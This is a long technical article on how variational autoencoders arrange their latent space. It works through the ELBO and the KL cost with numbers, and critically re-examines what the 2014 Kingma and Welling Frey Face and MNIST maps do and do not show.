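# Latent-space structure of variational autoencoders: what the 2014 face and digit experiments of Kingma and Welling do and do not show

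## How a variational autoencoder learns a latent space

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a machine-learning model that compresses data, most often images, into short lists of numbers, called codes, and turns codes back into data. It consists of two neural networks trained together, an encoder that turns images into codes and a decoder that turns codes into images. The space of all possible codes is the latent space. Because the decoder accepts any point in that space, the model can also generate images that were never in the training set. Kingma and Welling introduced the method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which is usually dated to 2014, the year of its conference publication. When each code has only two numbers, the latent space can be printed as a flat map, and the paper includes two such maps, one of faces and one of handwritten digits. How much these maps can show depends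 on how training produces them.

### Ordinary autoencoders and their gaps

An ordinary autoencoder has the same two networks but does not use probability. The encoder computes a code $z = f(x)$ from an image $x$, the decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{x} = g(z)$, and training adjusts both networks to make the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small on average (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). The code has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the networks cannot simply copy the pixels.

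That objective does not cover codes that no training image occupies. In an extreme case, each image is encoded as a single number and the networks are flexible enough to memorise the training set. The encoder could assign a thousand training images to the numbers 1 to 1,000 in any order, and the decoder could reconstruct each image perfectly from its number. But the decoder never received 412.5 during training, so its output there is whatever the weights happen to give. *Generative Models* (2026) also uses a one-dimensional toy case to show that the best possible reconstruction is compatible with severe overfitting. *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2017) describes training images as generally occupying separate zones scattered around the latent space, with holes between them where the decoder has had no training.

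Holes in the latent space can ruin generation, but they don't always. *Variational Autoencoders Without the Variation* (2022) cites earlier results in which plain autoencoders, with no extra regularisation, generated data better than VAEs once the experimenters dropped the assumption that codes follow a standard Gaussian. So part of the problem is probably where one samples. Training doesn't constrain where an ordinary autoencoder places its codes, so there is no particular reason for a randomly drawn code to land near them. A VAE fixes the sampling region in advance and trains the networks to fill it.

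### The generative model and the encoder

The model assumes that each image is made in two steps. The first step draws a code $z$ from the prior, $N(0, I)$, so each latent dimension is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second step draws the image $x$ from $p(x|z)$, the distribution over images that the decoder outputs when given $z$. For black-and-white pixels, this distribution is a probability per pixel; for grey levels, Kingma and Welling used a Gaussian.

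Training aims to make the real images probable under this model. The probability of one image is an average over every code that might have produced it, $p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and with a neural network as decoder this integral cannot be computed exactly. The encoder gets around this by giving, for each image, a distribution over the codes likely to have produced it. This distribution, the approximate posterior $q(z|x)$, has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension. It is called diagonal because the noise in each dimension is independent of the noise in the others. Kingma and Welling describe the diagonal form in a footnote as a simplifying choice, not a limitation of the method, but it considerably affects which way the axes of the latent space point.

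There is a technical obstacle. Training works by computing how a small change in each network weight would change the objective, and a random draw in the middle of the calculation blocks that computation. The remedy is to draw the randomness separately: take $\epsilon$ from $N(0,1)$ and set

$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon.$$

If $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and the draw is $\epsilon = -0.6$, then $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon = 0.7$. Once $\epsilon$ is drawn, $z$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and its rate of change is 1 with respect to $\mu$ and $-0.6$ with respect to $\sigma$. Writing $z$ this way is called the reparameterisation trick. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough if each training step used a large enough batch, such as 100 images.

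The same noise gives an image a slightly different code each time it passes through the model, so the decoder has to learn to produce that image from a whole neighbourhood of codes. A code like 412 can no longer be isolated, with untrained codes on both sides, unless $\sigma$ shrinks to almost nothing, which the training objective penalises heavily.

### The lower bound

Since $\log p(x)$ is out of reach, a VAE maximises a quantity that can never exceed it:

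$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, show that the gap between the two sides is the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) of the encoder's distribution from the exact posterior. The exact posterior is the distribution over codes that the decoder and the prior jointly imply for that image. Raising the bound therefore approximately raises the probability of the data and brings the encoder's distribution closer to the exact posterior.

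The expectation on the left of the minus sign measures reconstruction. The encoder turns an image into a distribution over codes, the decoder decodes a code drawn from it, and the term measures how probable the original image is under the decoder's output. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, the log-probability is a constant minus a multiple of the squared pixel error, so the term includes the ordinary autoencoder's loss. Shirvani connects this term with the blurriness of VAE images. When two different images share a code, the output that minimizes the squared error is their pixel-by-pixel average.

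The KL term penalizes differences between an image's posterior and the prior. For Gaussians, it has an exact formula, which is a sum over latent dimensions.

### What one latent dimension costs

For a single dimension the charge is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2\right),$$

with natural logarithms, so that the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Put in $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$:

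$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386\right) \approx 0.82 \text{ nats}.$$

Shifting the mean away from zero contributes 0.50 of this KL penalty, and narrowing the noise to half the prior's width contributes 0.32. The penalty is zero only at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. A dimension with these values for every image is inactive, because its code is noise that carries no information about the image. Kingma and Welling report that training can get stuck close to this state, because early on the reconstruction term is too weak to pull the posteriors away from the prior.

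The 0.82 nats of KL divergence let the decoder tell this image's code apart from other images' codes. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each latent dimension as a noisy communication channel. The channel carries more information if the means of different images spread out or if the noise around each mean shrinks, and either change raises the KL term. Averaged over images, that term is an upper limit on the information the code can transmit per image. A difference of 0.82 in log-probability is a factor of about 2.3 in probability, so using the dimension for this image improves the training objective only if the decoder makes the original image, on (geometric) average, more than 2.3 times as probable as it would with the dimension unused.

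The formula also shows how the KL term discourages the thousand isolated points, by penalizing both narrow distributions and distant means. With $\mu = 1$, the KL term is 2.31 nats at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 4.61 at $\sigma = 0.01$, and it grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. With $\sigma = 0.5$, moving the mean out to 3 raises it to 4.82. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes how, without a KL term, each image would get a narrow and very distant spot of its own. Some narrowness and distance can still be worthwhile if they improve reconstruction enough, and trained models do have a nonzero KL term. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (Bauer and Mnih, 2018) reports an average KL term of 25.8 nats per image, alongside a reconstruction loss of 63.2, for a VAE trained on the MNIST handwritten digits.

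### Which parts of the space the data occupy

The KL penalty is computed for each image separately, but whether the latent space has a hole depends on all the images together. Holes appear in the aggregated posterior, which is the average of the approximate posteriors over the training set. Suppose a model of one person's face has two latent dimensions, one for head angle and one for smile, and the person never smiled while looking far to the left. The aggregated posterior then has little density in the region for that combination, even though the prior gives that region the same weight as the one for smiling while looking far to the right.

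The average KL term is exactly the sum of the information that codes carry about images and the divergence of the aggregated posterior from the prior. Training therefore pushes the encoded data to fill the region from which one samples. Bauer and Mnih write that trained VAEs usually still have some holes, regions that are probable under the prior but contain almost no encoded data, and that codes from these holes typically decode to images unlike the data. They took a trained digit model and, without changing its encoder or decoder, learned a filter that rejects prior draws from poorly occupied regions. The KL term fell from 25.8 to 24.1 nats, and reconstruction stayed at 63.2. Since the encoder was fixed, the information in the codes could not have changed, so at least 1.7 of the original 25.8 nats came from the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior.

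A grid of decoded images shows none of this. In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, Kalinin (2026) plots a two-dimensional digit model first as the positions of the encoded images and then as the images the decoder generates across the plane, and notes that the two plots can be used to answer different questions. A point can be probable under the prior, have few encoded images near it, and still decode to something that a separate classifier labels with confidence.

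### Two sliders: the remaining vocabulary

A *factor of variation* is a property that differs between images. For the face with two sliders, the factors are head angle and smile. In a set of rendered objects, they might be position, size or lighting.

A *latent traversal* is a row of images that shows what one slider does. Burgess and colleagues encode a real image, move one latent dimension from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode at each step. For the face, we would encode one photograph, then move the first slider while holding the second fixed and see how the decoded face changes.

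A code is *disentangled* when each slider tracks only one factor. If the first slider turns the head and also widens the smile, the code is entangled. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed numerical criteria when, by their account, the standard evaluation was still visual inspection. Their framework scores whether each latent dimension captures at most one factor (disentanglement in the narrow sense), whether a single dimension is enough to capture each factor (completeness), and how well the whole code predicts the factor (informativeness). These scores need to be read together because, as *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) proves, under its assumptions and with enough data, disentanglement and completeness both approach a perfect 1 for a code that captures some factors perfectly and drops the rest. For example,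 a model that recorded head angle perfectly but nothing about the smile could score near 1 on both.

*Identifiability* means that the data and the model's assumptions determine the latent variables, up to harmless relabelling such as swapping the sliders or reversing one. Suppose someone rotates the plane of codes by 45 degrees and builds a new decoder that undoes the rotation before drawing the face. Each slider now mixes angle and smile. Rotation does not change the standard Gaussian prior, so the new model generates the same faces with the same probabilities, and both models fit any set of photographs equally well.

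The decoder's *Jacobian* is a table of the rates at which each pixel changes with each latent dimension. It has one row per pixel and one column per latent dimension, or slider. The row for a pixel at the corner of the mouth might show that it darkens at a rate of 0.3 per unit of the smile slider and 0.02 per unit of the head slider. The smile column, laid out as an image, shows how each pixel would respond to a tiny change in that slider. These rates generally differ from one point in the latent space to another.

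### Smoothness, information and axes

Someone who looks at a grid of generated faces in which the head gradually turns may conclude that the map is smooth, that it holds information about head angle, or that one of its axes *is* head angle. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Smoothness means that a small step in the code makes a small change in the image. The usual decoder network provides some smoothness automatically because it is a continuous function, so small enough steps would give gradual transitions between almost any two outputs. The steepness of these transitions has to be measured. Whether the in-between images resemble anything real also has to be checked, because, as Kalinin points out, neighbouring outputs of a continuous decoder need not all occur in the data.

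The information claim concerns how accurately the head angle can be predicted from the code alone. The usual test is to train a predictor on codes paired with known angles. *DCI-ES* (2022) cautions that the predictor must be powerful enough to extract the information in the code, since otherwise a low score may reflect a weak predictor. The 45-degree model does as well on this test as the original because the two slider values together still determine the angle.

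An axis represents head angle alone only if moving along it changes the angle but not the smile, from any starting point, and moving along the other axis does not change the angle. The 45-degree model does not meet these conditions.

An experiment by Burgess and colleagues shows that a VAE can encode the factors that vary in its images without giving each one its own latent dimension or making the latent space smooth throughout. Their images showed a single blurry blob on a black background, and only its horizontal and vertical position varied. A standard VAE captured the position but spread these two factors over four latent dimensions. Small steps in the latent space mostly shifted the blob a little, but at certain boundaries they made it jump. Reconstructions near those boundaries were often poor, and some showed two blobs. A variant that multiplied the KL term by 150 used two dimensions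 and had no such breaks.

An axis that lines up with the structure of the map may still represent more than one thing. In a simplified model of a VAE, Kalinin finds that putting a class label on a coordinate that already encodes a continuous variation can incur a smaller penalty than activating a new coordinate. One coordinate can then control both what the object is and how it varies, even when all the directions of change are locally at right angles to one another.

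## The 2014 face and digit maps: what was done and what was reported

The two maps appear in a paper about a training algorithm. Kingma and Welling designed it to fit models with continuous latent variables when the exact posterior cannot be computed and the dataset is too large for slow sampling methods. Their experiments compare it with two older algorithms, and the maps are not part of that comparison.

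One of the older algorithms was wake-sleep, from 1995, which also trains an encoder and a decoder. It trains the decoder on codes that the encoder gives to real images, and the encoder on images that the decoder has generated. Kingma and Welling object that the encoder's updates then reduce $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, whereas raising the lower bound requires reducing $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. They used the same encoder for both algorithms, tracked the lower bound during training, and repeated the comparison for latent spaces of several sizes. The bound rose considerably faster and ended higher with their algorithm every time.

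The other was Monte Carlo EM, which has no encoder. For each image, it runs a random walk through the latent space to sample codes from the exact posterior, then fits the decoder to those codes. This is accurate if the walks run long enough, but it is slow on large datasets because every image needs its own walk. This comparison used an estimate of $\log p(x)$ itself, which was reliable only for very small latent spaces, so the models had three latent variables and 100 hidden units.

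The images came from the MNIST digit set and the Frey Face set. Each network had one hidden layer. In the lower-bound runs, this layer had 500 units for the digits but only 200 for the faces, because the face set is much smaller and the model could overfit it. The first version of the paper describes only the decoder with one probability per pixel. The later version adds the Gaussian decoder for the faces. Training used batches of 100 images, small random starting weights and a mild penalty on large weights. Training on a million images (around 500 passes through the faces, or 17 through the digits) took about 20 minutes on an ageing four-core processor.

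Kingma and Welling do not say which of these settings they used for the two-dimensional models plotted in the maps. The natural guess is 500 hidden units for the digit map and 200 for the face map, but the likelihood runs used 100, so the maps may have used a different number too. Kingma and Welling also do not say how long they trained the models or how many they trained before choosing these two.

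### Two pictures in an appendix

In the first version, the maps were a figure in the main text, in a section otherwise devoted to the two comparisons. In the later version, they are in an appendix, and the main text has two sentences on visualisation, one stating that the encoder can project data onto a low-dimensional manifold if the latent space is low-dimensional, and one referring the reader to the appendix.

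The labels under the maps are "Learned Frey Face manifold" and "Learned MNIST manifold". In machine learning, "manifold" is commonly used loosely to mean a low-dimensional surface near which the data concentrate. A face image with 560 pixels is one point in a space of 560 dimensions. As the two code numbers vary, the decoder's output traces a curved two-dimensional sheet through that space, and the map shows a selection of points from the sheet, laid out flat. Any decoder with two inputs, even an untrained one, produces such a sheet, and training moves the sheet close to real images.

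Kingma and Welling made the maps by picking codes, running the decoder on them and printing the output. The sentence about projection does not quite match these pictures, because projecting data means running photographs through the encoder and marking where they land, and the maps contain no photographs or marks.

### From the page to the codes

To map the Gaussian latent space, Kingma and Welling took equally spaced points on the unit square, so that both page coordinates run between 0 and 1, and passed each coordinate through the inverse cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard Gaussian. The CDF turns a value into the share of the distribution that lies below it, and the inverse turns a share back into a value. Five per cent of a standard Gaussian lies below −1.64, so the page coordinate 0.05 becomes $z = -1.64$. Similarly, 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.95 becomes 1.64. Equal steps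 in $z$ would have given the rare outer codes as much space on the page as the common central ones.

Equal spacing on the page is therefore unequal spacing in $z$. For a row of pictures 0.1 apart, the left half of the row and the first picture past the middle work out as follows:

| Page coordinate | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code value $z$ | −1.64 | −1.04 | −0.67 | −0.39 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
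| Step from the previous picture | | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The advantage of this layout over evenly spaced codes is that equal areas of the map hold equal prior probability. If eights covered a tenth of the whole unit square, about a tenth of the images sampled from the model would be eights.

The disadvantage is that the grid's spacing distorts the apparent rate of change. If the head turned at a constant 20 degrees per unit of $z$, neighbouring pictures would differ by 5 degrees in the middle of the row and by 12 degrees at its edge, so the head would seem to turn faster towards the margins. The caption also does not give the grid's outermost coordinates, which must stop short of 0 and 1 because the inverse CDF is infinite there. If they were 0.05 and 0.95, the square between them would cover 81 per cent of the prior.

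The inverse CDF transforms each coordinate separately, so one latent dimension stays fixed along every row and the other along every column. Each row is therefore a latent traversal, although it starts from a chosen code rather than from the code of a photograph.

The grid plots $p(x|z)$ at each point. A single image can't show a whole distribution, so the faces presumably show its mean. A random sample from a Gaussian decoder would look grainier, since sampling adds separate noise to each pixel.

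Like any grid of decoded images, the maps do not show which regions the data occupy. Plotting the encoded frames as dots on the same square would have shown this, but the paper has no such plot.

The face set came without labels for head angle or expression, and Kingma and Welling added none. They also report no measure of disentanglement. (Eastwood and Williams proposed their criteria for it in 2018.) They show only one map per dataset, so a reader cannot see what a second seed would have produced. The small variance they mention refers to noise in the estimated lower bound, not to differences between training runs. They do not claim that an axis of the face map corresponds to rotation or expression. The closest they come is a remark in the introduction that the encoder can be used for "recognition, representation or visualization purposes".

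The paper is about an optimisation method, so this is a problem only when someone uses the map as evidence for a different claim.

### One man in front of a camera

Kingma and Welling took the Frey Face dataset from *Data for MATLAB hackers*, a web page by the machine-learning researcher Sam Roweis. The page lists almost 2,000 images of one man, Brendan Frey, from sequential frames of a small video. The exact count is 1,965, according to *Frey Faces*, a help page for loon.data, a software package that redistributes the set. Each image is 20 by 28 pixels, or 560 grey values. The whole set has about 1.1 million grey values, roughly the number of pixels in a one-megapixel photograph.

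The 1,965 face images are even less varied than their number suggests, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, the whole video would last about 65 seconds, though the pages that distribute the set give no frame rate. MNIST has about thirty times as many training images, roughly 6,000 of each digit, and each is a separate piece of handwriting.

The set has no labels for pose or expression. In the version that R Documentation's *frey_faces* describes, each row holds the 560 pixel values and a colour that marks the frame's place in the sequence, from red for the first to purple for the last. The colour shows when a frame occurred, but a researcher would have to look at the picture to learn where the head was pointing. Roweis does not seem to have regarded the set as a serious sample of faces, since just above its entry he refers anyone who wants "a real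 face dataset" to Labelled Faces in the Wild.

### How the map acquired its axes

*Deep Learning*, a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), probably did much to spread the idea that the face map shows rotation and expression. The wording changed while the book was being written.

An early form appears in a draft chapter of March 2015, *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning*. Before the map, a figure shows photographs from another collection, the QMUL Multiview Face Dataset, whose subjects moved their heads to cover two angles of rotation. The photographs are laid out with one angle along each axis. The draft then says that learning algorithms should ideally "discover and disentangle such factors", and presents the map of Frey's face as an example of "such a feat".

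The chapter compares the QMUL photographs, which people had arranged by known angles, with images of Frey's face, which the algorithm had arranged. Nobody had recorded the angles of Frey's face, so the algorithm's layout couldn't be checked against them. Testing whether the algorithm could arrange faces by angle would have required training the model on faces with known rotation.

The same draft adds that the algorithm "actually discovered" two independent factors, angle of rotation and emotional expression. A later draft of another chapter, *Deep Generative Models*, repeats the claim but drops the word "actually" and any mention of a feat. In a later copy of the whole book, that chapter's sentence is slightly longer and says the algorithm "discovered two independent factors of variation present in images of faces".

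The caption under the map is almost the same in all three versions, and it is more careful than the main text. According to the caption, the horizontal dimension "mostly corresponds to a rotation of the face", while the vertical one corresponds to emotional expression, with no such qualification. If moving horizontally mostly turns the head, it also changes something else, and in this video the obvious candidate is the expression. The code would then be partly entangled, which is hard to reconcile with the discovery of two independent factors. The caption is probably the better description of the picture.

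The caption also wrongly describes the codes as lying on a uniform grid, when they are evenly spaced only on the page. But it states plainly that the images come from the model and not from the training set, which casual readers can easily miss. It also notes that the data may have many more than two dimensions, and that two were used because they can be plotted.

The two code numbers are independent under the prior because Kingma and Welling chose a standard Gaussian before training began. They also chose to use two numbers, so training discovered neither the independence nor the number of dimensions. Whether head angle and expression are independent *in the video* is a separate question that depends on what Frey did in front of the camera. If he grinned mostly while facing the lens, the two are dependent. Neither the paper nor the textbook reports a measurement of this.

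The textbook passage also makes a weaker, more defensible claim. *Deep Generative Models* calls the VAE an excellent manifold learning algorithm because training the two networks together forces the model to learn "a predictable coordinate system that the encoder can capture". A coordinate system only has to locate things, as latitude and longitude locate every town in France without measuring anything else about it. A model's coordinate system for Frey's face can therefore be good even if its axes correspond to no property that anyone would name.

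The same chapter describes work by Dosovitskiy and colleagues from 2015 on computer-rendered chairs. They gave a network the settings of the rendering program, such as the choice of chair and its position, and trained it to produce the image, so each input had a known meaning. For a VAE, as the chapter points out, nobody supplies the codes, and training determines how the latent space is arranged. The face map comes from a VAE, but the textbook describes its axes as if people had chosen their meanings in advance.

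The course notes *The variational auto-encoder* draw a more limited conclusion from VAE faces, which is that one can interpolate between expressions by interpolating between codes. This doesn't require either axis to mean anything.

### Earlier maps of the same face

By 2013, this video was a familiar test case. *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding* (Roweis and Saul, 2000) had used Frey's face to demonstrate locally linear embedding (LLE), which involves no neural network. LLE first finds each image's nearest neighbours in pixel space, then computes the weighted sum of those neighbours that best reproduces the image. Finally, it places all the images on a plane so that the same weights reproduce each image's position from its neighbours' positions as closely as possible. This last step is an eigenvalue problem, so unlike network training, it can't get stuck in a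 local minimum.

Roweis and Saul plotted the faces in the first two LLE coordinates and printed photographs next to some of the points. They also followed a path through the plot and described the faces along it as showing one mode of variability in pose and expression. So the two properties that the textbook credits the VAE with discovering had appeared thirteen years earlier in the results of a method with no prior, decoder or lower bound.

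Pose and expression did not appear as axes of the map. They changed together along a path that Roweis and Saul had picked out by eye. LLE gives no reason to expect such axes, because the weights fit equally well when the finished map is rotated. Saul and Roweis (2003), in *Think Globally, Fit Locally*, later applied the method to faces, lips and handwritten digits, and reported both successes and failures.

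The Gaussian process latent variable model, which Neil Lawrence introduced in the early 2000s and also applied to the Frey frames, is closer to the VAE. Like a VAE, it places a Gaussian prior on the codes and maps them smoothly to images. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, in place of a decoder network. In its basic form it has no encoder, so training adjusts each image's code directly. Lawrence's model could also generate new faces from points on its plane, so even a map with a face at every point was not new in 2013.

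The VAE's additions were mostly practical. Its encoder can place a new image on the map in one step, and it trains on small batches, so the method extends to datasets far larger than one short video. The LLE figure is more informative in one respect, because it shows where the real photographs fall. The VAE paper has no such plot.

### What else the face map could have shown

The video shows one man, so his identity, age and skull shape stay constant. His head direction and expression vary, and perhaps the framing or light shifts slightly. A model that has to reconstruct these frames from two numbers will use them to encode whatever changes the pixels most, and there are few candidates. Any method that reconstructs the frames at all is therefore almost certain to show head rotation and expression somewhere on the map.

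The training objective makes this even more likely. *Deep Generative Models* notes that VAEs with Gaussian decoders tend to ignore features that occupy few pixels or barely change their brightness. In a picture 20 pixels wide, turning the head moves nearly every edge, while narrowing an eye changes only a handful of pixels. If the training photos had shown a hundred people under different lighting, the two latent numbers might well have encoded lighting and skin tone, and the map might have shown little rotation.

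"Emotional expression" is also a broad label, because expression is not a single quantity. A smile, a pout and a frown have no natural order on a line, so almost any vertical sequence of changing faces would count as variation in expression. Head angle, by contrast, is a quantity, so a claim that it increases from left to right can be wrong. With one axis labelled as rotation, nearly everything else that varies in this video falls under the other label. A reader asked to name the two axes would have struggled to come up with a different pair of names.

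If the textbook's caption is right, the map is arranged more tidily than it had to be, which is a real observation about one trained model. Turning and expression might instead have run diagonally across the page. A frowning Frey might have appeared in two separate places, or the head might have turned one way along the top of the map and the other way along the bottom.

A latent axis could roughly match turning by chance. Suppose that turning and expression follow straight lines at right angles in the latent plane, and that training leaves their orientation to chance. The angle between the direction of turning and the nearest axis is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 45 degrees, so one run in three would land within 15 degrees. At 15 degrees, a step of length 1 along that axis moves the code 0.97 in the direction of turning and 0.26 in the direction of expression, and a viewer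 could fairly report that the axis "mostly" corresponds to rotation. The straight lines are an idealisation, but the calculation suggests that a single map can establish little. A systematic tendency to align the axes would show up over many seeds, but Kingma and Welling printed a map from only one.

The digit map is a useful comparison because the same algorithm and prior produced it. Handwritten digits also vary continuously, for example in slant and stroke thickness. But the two numbers also have to encode which of the ten digits is shown, so the map is divided into regions of different digits, with blended shapes between them. The textbook's caption calls it a map of the MNIST manifold and names no factor for either axis.

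## How images come to be arranged on the map

The training objective does not directly reward giving similar images nearby codes. Even so, the face map changes gradually from one picture to the next, and most images of the same digit appear together on the digit map. This order comes from the encoder's noise combined with the KL term, which discourages the codes from spreading out.

### Why neighbours look alike

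The encoder adds noise to every code, so two images with nearby means will sometimes produce the same $z$. The decoder can output only one image for that $z$, so it will be wrong for at least one of the two. If both are equally likely, the image halfway between them minimizes the expected squared error, which is then a quarter of the squared distance between the originals. Confusing two frames that differ by 40 grey levels in every pixel therefore produces 400 times as much error as confusing two frames that differ by 2.

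Distant means or very narrow noise would avoid the confusion, but the KL term penalises both. *Nonparametric Inference for Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Bodin, Malik and colleagues, 2017) calls the result a "tight packing" of the data around a shared origin. Kalinin derives that in an ideally trained VAE with a diagonal posterior, the codes, noise included, have mean 0 and mean square 1 in each latent dimension. The total spread is therefore fixed, and some images have to overlap.

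Training affects which images end up next to each other on the map. Each update to the encoder tends to move an image's code towards places where the decoder's output looks more like that image, and similar images already occupy most of those places. Kalinin shows the same tendency in a small calculation. He represented six digits by their average images, placed them along a single latent dimension and compared all 360 distinct orderings. The loss is lower when similar digits are next to each other and the two least similar digits are not.

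### What the decoder outputs where codes overlap

The best output for overlapping codes has an exact formula. Hold the encoder fixed and consider one point $z$. Each training image $x_i$ produces this code with density $q(z|x_i)$, so the decoder's choice of output $g$ at this point contributes

$$\sum_i q(z|x_i)\,\|x_i - g\|^2$$

to the reconstruction error. The KL term does not involve the decoder. Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives $\sum_i q(z|x_i)(x_i - g) = 0$, and therefore

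$$g^*(z) = \frac{\sum_i q(z|x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_j q(z|x_j)}.$$

The decoder's best output at $z$ is an average of the training images, each weighted by its posterior density at $z$. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) gives this formula, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives it as the solution to an ordinary least-squares problem. The formula also holds for a decoder that outputs one probability per pixel, as in the digit model. If images with a certain pixel white have half the weight at $z$, the best probability for that pixel is 0.5.

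Suppose a model has one latent dimension and two training images, with means at −1 and +1 and $\sigma = 0.5$ for both. At $z = 0.25$ the densities are proportional to $e^{-(1.25)^2/0.5} = 0.044$ for the left image and $e^{-(0.75)^2/0.5} = 0.325$ for the right one. The right image's share is $0.325/(0.325+0.044)$, or 88 per cent, and the left image supplies the other 12. The same calculation at other points gives a smooth transition:

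| $z$ | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image at +1 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

Less noise makes the transition steeper. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the right-hand image would already make up 99.97 per cent of the output at $z = 0.25$.

The calculation does not depend on what the two images show, so the row of outputs would be just as smooth if they were a face and a teapot. If they showed Frey looking left and Frey looking right, the best output at $z = 0$ would be an overlay of both faces, with two noses. A front-facing Frey appears in the middle of a real map because the video contains front-facing frames and the encoder has placed them there. Each point then averages nearly identical frames, and the row looks like a turning head. Noise, averaging and many similar frames are enough to produce that row, so its smoothness is not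 evidence that the model has learned rotation as a factor. Kingma and Welling do not report the harder test of removing the front-facing frames from the training set and checking whether the decoder still generates a face in the gap.

A real decoder only approximates the formula, because it is a network of limited size whose output at one point constrains its output nearby. But the averaging still occurs in practice. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017) attributes the fuzziness of VAE samples to this averaging, and argues that the cause is the encoder's distribution and not maximum likelihood as such.

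Rezende and Viola also work out the opposite extreme, in which the encoder can output any distribution and the decoder can be any function. The best solution then divides the latent space into non-overlapping tiles of equal prior probability, one for each training image, so the images do not blend. Neighbouring images need not look alike, because swapping the images on two tiles leaves the lower bound unchanged. The order on a map therefore depends on the model's limitations, above all the Gaussian shape of the noise and the smoothness of the networks.

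### Ten digits on one plane

Several later works trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on MNIST and plotted the encoded images, coloured by digit. *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021) plots all 10,000 test images, and some digits form rough clusters even though training used no labels. In *Cautious Active Clustering* (2020), the 4s mix with the 9s, and the 3s with the 5s and 8s. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) also finds 4s and 9s side by side, and notes that an image generated from that area may look somewhat like both.

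Similar digits should lie near each other on the map, because letting their codes overlap adds little reconstruction error. A 4 with a nearly closed top, for example, differs from a 9 in only a few pixels. In Kalinin's two-dimensional calculations with average digit images, similar digits also tend to share a border, although he cautions that a map trained on individual handwritten images can look different.

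*Latent space conditioning for improved classification and anomaly detection* (2019) describes the clusters as inconsistent in shape and heavily overlapping. It attributes the overlap partly to real resemblance between digits and partly to fitting all ten classes into a single Gaussian prior.

A plane also limits how many pairs of digits can be neighbours. Ten digits make 45 pairs. If each digit occupied one connected region of the plane, at most 24 of those pairs could share a border longer than a single point. A row across the digit map may therefore pass through a third digit between two others, and that digit need not be a natural intermediate between them.

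At the borders between digits, a continuous decoder outputs blends. A blend of a 4 and a 9 may pass for either, but a blend of a 0 and a 1 would look more like a ring with a bar through it, which is not a digit. The weighted average is the best available output at those points, so such shapes don't indicate that training failed.

*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) finds the borders without using labels. The method decodes a code into an image, encodes that image again and records how far and in which direction the code has moved. Neighbouring codes move apart at a border. In a two-dimensional MNIST model, the image changed clearly at these borders. At some the digit changed, but at others the stroke thickness did, so thickness can also divide the plane into regions.

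### Slant and thickness within one digit

Within the region for one digit, the codes still have to record how that digit was written. Slant *follows an axis* only if the same movement, say from left to right, increases it in every region of the map. Slant may instead have only a *local direction*, which could be to the right among the 1s and diagonally upwards among the 7s. The irregular shapes of the clusters make local directions more plausible, because the main variation within a long, narrow region probably runs along its length. Plots coloured only by digit cannot show which possibility is correct.

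In Kalinin's experiment with rotated digits, neither of the VAE's two latent dimensions represents orientation or digit identity over the whole map. He trained the VAE on images of 0, 1, 3 and 8 rotated through random angles. The digits formed nested rings around a common centre, from the 0s at a radius of 0.40 to the 1s at 2.24, and orientation varied around each ring. A horizontal step from the rightmost point of a ring therefore leads towards another digit, while the same step from the top of the ring changes the orientation.

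The rings also show that images are placed by pixel similarity even when this conflicts with the factor a person would name, here the angle of rotation. The digits 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down. In separate models of each, images 180 degrees apart had codes only 0.17 to 0.67 apart on average, while images 90 degrees apart had codes about 2.7 apart. A full turn of the image took the code around its ring twice.

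(Rotation through a full circle is an extreme case, and ordinary handwriting slants over a much smaller range, which could fit on a short, fairly straight line.)

### How much the codes reveal and how well they fill the prior

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, derive the split of the average KL term into the information that codes carry and the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. Number the $N$ training images, let $n$ be the number of a randomly chosen one, and let $q(z)$ be the aggregated posterior. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm gives

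$$\log\frac{q(z|x_n)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|x_n)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

Averaging over images and their codes turns the left side into the average KL term. On the right, the first part becomes the mutual information $I(n;z)$, which measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The second becomes the divergence of the aggregated posterior from the prior. The lower bound, averaged over images, is therefore

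$$\text{reconstruction} \;-\; I(n;z) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

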